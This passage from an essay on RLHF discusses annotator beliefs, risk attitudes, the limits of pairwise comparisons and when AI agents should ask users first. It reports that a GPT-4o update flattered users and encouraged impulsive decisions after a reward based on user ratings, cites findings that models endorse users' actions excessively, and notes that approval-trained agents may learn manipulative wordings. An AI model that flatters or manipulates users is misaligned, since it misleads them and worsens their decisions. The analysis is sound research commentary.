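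Their most practical suggestion is to show annotators 5 to 8 per cent of the items twice, which would catch anyone who answers at random. They also describe a problem this would miss. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Both could answer consistently, and the reward model would combine their answers as though they measured the same thing.

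### False beliefs about the system

Even an annotator's firm preferences can train a reward model badly if she is wrong about what the system can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a quick road along the edge of a cliff or a slow, safe one. An annotator who thinks the car will drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road. If the car learns to take that road but not to drive perfectly, it may go over the edge.

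They prove a limit on the damage in a simple setting, where annotators make no random errors and the system learns a separate action for each situation. If the annotator misjudges the long-run value of one action by δ, the system loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 could cause a loss of up to 10.

They also simulated an agent that had to reach a goal on a small grid without falling off a cliff. It sometimes moved at random, and the simulated annotator might have a wrong idea of how often. These are the agent's average returns:

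| Random moves the annotator assumes | Actual rate 0% | Actual rate 10% | Actual rate 30% | Actual rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

In three of the four columns, the agent did best when the annotator had the correct belief about how often it moved at random. In the fourth, where the agent moved at random 10 per cent of the time, it did better when the annotator assumed it never moved at random.

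To see whether real people's answers depend on such beliefs, Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting between lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of a car driving legally, either faster or more cautiously. After excluding inattentive participants, the researchers analysed 46 people in each group, using only answers given with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crash were more likely to prefer cautious driving than those who had seen the car drive well. The effect was small, and neither video group differed significantly from the group that saw no video.

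These participants may all have agreed on how bad a crash is and how much a few minutes matter. A reward model that leaves out their beliefs would represent some of them as simply disliking speed. This is like Gertrude's mistake about the wine, and the remedy is similar. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators a representative sample of the system's behavior before asking for their preferences.

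Annotators may also be judging things that don't appear in the outputs. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out that someone comparing two unfinished solutions will favour the one she expects to succeed, even if neither has achieved anything yet. She may also judge a decision by what else could have been done. They therefore treat a preference as a judgement of how far each output falls short of the best alternative. Their method improved results on mathematical reasoning and human preference data, which makes it useful for training models but doesn't prove that annotators think this way.

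### When the reward absorbs a dislike of risk

A robot's actions usually have uncertain results, so the problem of separating benefit from attitudes to risk arises here too. Suppose a delivery robot can wait for a crowd to pass, with a certain loss of 1 unit, or push through, with a 1 per cent chance of bumping into someone. An annotator finds these options equally good. If the reward model is built on the assumption that she maximises expected utility, it will treat a collision as a loss of 100 units.

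But she may be giving the small chance too much weight. By Tversky and Kahneman's formula for losses, she treats a 1 per cent chance as about 4 per cent, so a collision is only about 25 times as bad for her as waiting. The mistake matters when the odds change. If the chance of a collision were 10 per cent, the robot would accept a delay of up to 10 units to avoid it. The annotator would treat that chance as about 17 per cent and accept a delay of only about 4 units.

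In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem with a simulated robot among pedestrians. They generated choices from artificial users, some of whom maximised expected utility while others followed prospect theory. When users followed prospect theory, a learner that allowed for it chose much better actions than a simpler one that assumed expected utility. The simpler learner did better when users maximised expected utility.

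This work is preliminary and had no human participants. Tung and colleagues scored each robot by how closely its actions matched what the artificial user would value, including her exaggerated fear of rare collisions, so a robot that copied her fear exactly would get a perfect score. Bleichrodt would want to use the same model to remove that distortion before deciding what the robot should do. Recovering both her values and her attitude to risk is useful on either view, but it doesn't settle which the robot should follow.

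### What comparisons lose

Suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer reply A and would gain 1 unit of well-being from getting it instead of reply B. The other 40 per cent prefer B and would gain 5 units from getting it instead of A. For every hundred people, giving everyone A would bring 60 units to those who prefer it, and giving everyone B would bring 200 units to those who prefer B. If everyone picks the reply they prefer, A still wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, and the reward model will give it the higher score.

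Inconsistent choices can help show how strongly people prefer a treatment. If people chose exactly as randomly as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, those with a mild preference for A would pick it only 73 per cent of the time, while those with a strong preference for B would almost always pick B. A would get only 44 per cent of the choices, and the reward model would favour B. But if people chose more consistently, with both groups' preferences counting five times as strongly in the formula, A would again get nearly 60 per cent. How much the developer can learn from the data about strength of preference therefore depends on how inconsistent people are, which the developer doesn't know.

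Halpern and colleagues argue more generally that two populations can produce identical comparisons even though different replies would benefit them most, unless the probability of choosing a reply rises linearly with the size of the preference. They also report a proof that the possible loss of well-being grows as people's choices become more reliable. With three or more replies, the best one could bring many times as much total well-being as the one the standard method selects. Other ways of combining the same comparisons can reduce the worst possible loss, but none can eliminate it.

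The result also depends on which other replies are in the data. With unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, the Bradley-Terry method ranks replies by how often they beat a randomly chosen alternative, which is essentially a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose the language model also writes C, a clumsier version of B. The 60 per cent rank A first, then B, then C, while the 40 per cent rank B first, then C, then A. A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and always beats C, so its average is 70 per cent. B now gets the highest score, even though 60 per cent of people still prefer A to B.

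Better questions could recover some of the lost information. If people choose each of two replies half the time, they may be indifferent, or evenly divided between strong opposing preferences. Asking each person twice would help distinguish these cases, because indifferent people would often change their answer. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. The time people take to answer can also show how strongly they feel.

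Even perfect information about strength of preference wouldn't settle how to combine people's interests. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply that gives everyone 2 units of benefit with one that gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. The totals are the same, but someone who gives priority to the worse off would choose the first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could address the same concern by choosing annotators from the people a harmful output would affect most, who may also know more about the harm.

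### When people approve of what doesn't help them

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In a trial before the release, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

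These users were judging replies to their own questions, so the problem wasn't that they misunderstood what someone else wanted. They liked the replies when they read them, but that doesn't mean the replies left them better off.

Later experiments found the same gap. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues (2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering replies made people surer that they were in the right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Yet participants rated these replies higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. Some of them may have been in the right and better off not apologising, but the model would have encouraged them either way, so their high ratings were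 poor evidence that its advice was good.

Flattery can also change what people want. Someone who gets used to constant agreement may start to dislike honest criticism and rate it lower. A developer who looked only at the ratings would see users growing more pleased with the model. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system's success in satisfying people's expressed preferences can't show whether it respects their choices or has influenced what they want.

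Users' approval still has some value. OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer can give less weight to approval when a reply agrees with the user, just as a doctor gives less weight to a patient's answer to a leading question.

### Should AI systems aim to satisfy preferences?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think better data would not be enough. They object to making preference satisfaction the goal of an AI system. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reasons. Someone may prefer a reply because it is honest or because it is short. A system that learns only which reply they chose can't predict how they would judge a long, honest one.

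A single scale may not be able to represent everything a person values. Someone deciding whether to leave a democratic but poor country for a rich one without political freedom may be unable to compare the two. A reward model has to rank them anyway, because it gives every option a number. When a person's preferences change for reasons other than learning something new, neither the old preferences nor the new ones show which an AI system should follow.

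Their alternative is to train each AI system to meet standards suited to its role. A general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would, which includes understanding the user's values, leaving hard choices to her and refusing to harm others. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) applies this criticism to direct preference optimisation as well as to RLHF. Another paper titled *Position* (2026) proposes fixed requirements of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, within which systems could adapt to people's different values. An honesty requirement might have prevented the worst of GPT-4o's flattery, however much users liked it.

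The best defence of preference learning relies on Halpern and colleagues' observation that people are much better at recognising a good reply than at describing what makes it good. Nobody has written down rules that separate a kind refusal from a cold one in every conversation, but annotators can usually tell which is which, so their comparisons are evidence about a standard that is hard to state. This defence doesn't depend on the view that well-being consists in satisfied preferences.

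Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept this. They think reward learning suits limited tasks such as planning a trip or solving mathematics homework, where people readily trade one value against another. They also argue that RLHF already teaches systems standards such as helpfulness, although developers describe it as matching preferences. Their own proposal would also rely on people's judgements about what a good assistant does, and those judgements could be inconsistent or depend on wording. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what to do when comparisons conflict with the standard, rather than about whether to collect them. If most annotators preferred a flattering reply, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could say that the annotators had judged badly, but a developer who aimed only to match their preferences would have no grounds for saying so.

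Developers can do without human judgement when a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of mathematics and programming. But Kim and colleagues note that reliable checks are hard to build for customer service, teaching and decisions where safety matters. They are also hard to build for advice about which treatment to have.

### Whose attitude to risk should an AI agent have?

Some AI systems act for people by driving cars, trading shares or monitoring patients, and the results are usually uncertain. Thoma notes in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that designers normally build such agents to maximise the expected value of some measure of success. This makes the agents neutral about risk, even though many people reasonably aren't.

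In Thoma's first example, an automated rescue centre can send its team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three and will otherwise save nobody. A risk-neutral agent chooses the second because the expected number of lives saved is 1.5 rather than one. It would do so even if the chance of success were only 34 per cent. She thinks that many human coordinators would save the one person for certain, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

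In her second example, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes leads to fewer expected deaths (0.002 rather than 0.003), but many drivers would stay in their lane to avoid any chance of killing two people.

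Thoma thinks the right design depends on whom the agent represents. If it acts for an individual driver or coordinator, it should be able to share that person's caution. But a designer or regulator decides how thousands of agents will act. Over 100 independent rescues, always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. Over 100,000 encounters on the road, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. For the designer, being neutral about risk will almost certainly produce the better result.

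When the two approaches lead to different actions, an agent can't follow both, and Thoma sees serious drawbacks to either. More people will almost certainly die if designers make cars cautious to suit individual drivers. If they make rescue centres neutral about risk, a local coordinator may have to answer for a failed rescue that she would never have attempted. Thoma doesn't think it helps to say that designers and users share responsibility.

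It may help to ask who bears the risk, which in the rescue example is the four people whom the team might save. If they didn't know which accident they would be in, each would have a one in four chance of rescue under the cautious policy and a three in eight chance under the neutral one. Each either survives or doesn't, so a cautious person has as much reason as a daring one to want the higher chance. The coordinator's own caution therefore seems a poor reason to choose the cautious policy for them.

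The case for following a user's attitude to risk is much stronger when an agent is choosing between treatments for that user. If the agent makes the risk-neutral choice for thousands of cautious patients, they will almost certainly lose fewer years of life in total, but the years saved for others don't compensate the unlucky patients.

Thoma describes several ways to set an AI agent's attitude to risk. Users could choose a risk setting, or designers could survey people about typical cases and copy the most common judgement. If the user's attitude is unknown, the agent could adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, as Buchak recommends. A setting is the most direct way, but a person who is daring with money may be cautious about her health, so one setting for everything would often be wrong. A survey would be no better for someone with an unusual attitude.

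### When an agent should ask first

An agent that is unsure what its user wants can often ask her. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows a user's preferences, or that her preferences in one setting apply in another. When her options are hard to compare, it should help her understand them and leave the decision to her. But an agent that asked about everything would be useless, so it needs a way to decide when a question is worth the interruption.

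Suppose an AI agent estimates an 80 per cent chance that its user would prefer a particular hospital appointment. The wrong choice would reduce her well-being by 10 units, and answering a question would reduce it by 1. The expected loss from booking without asking is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, so the agent should ask. If the wrong choice would reduce her well-being by only 2 units, perhaps because she could easily change the appointment, the expected loss is 0.4 units and the agent should book without asking.

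Whether the agent should ask can depend on the user's attitude to risk. If she would lose 4 units from a wrong choice, the expected loss is 0.8, and a risk-neutral user would rather not be interrupted. A cautious user with Buchak's risk function r(p) = p² gives the 80 per cent chance of success a weight of 0.64. For her, booking without asking is as bad as a certain loss of 1.44 units (0.36 × 4), so she would prefer to be asked. The agent therefore needs some information about how cautious she is before it can decide whether to ask.

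The agent's wording can also influence her answer. If it asks whether to book "the safer operation", it has partly answered the question for her. If it was trained on users' approval, it may also have learned wordings that make people say yes. It would do better to give the chances of success and failure for each operation and let her compare them. A self-driving car approaching someone at the roadside has no time to ask, so its owner or designer has to decide beforehand how it should act.
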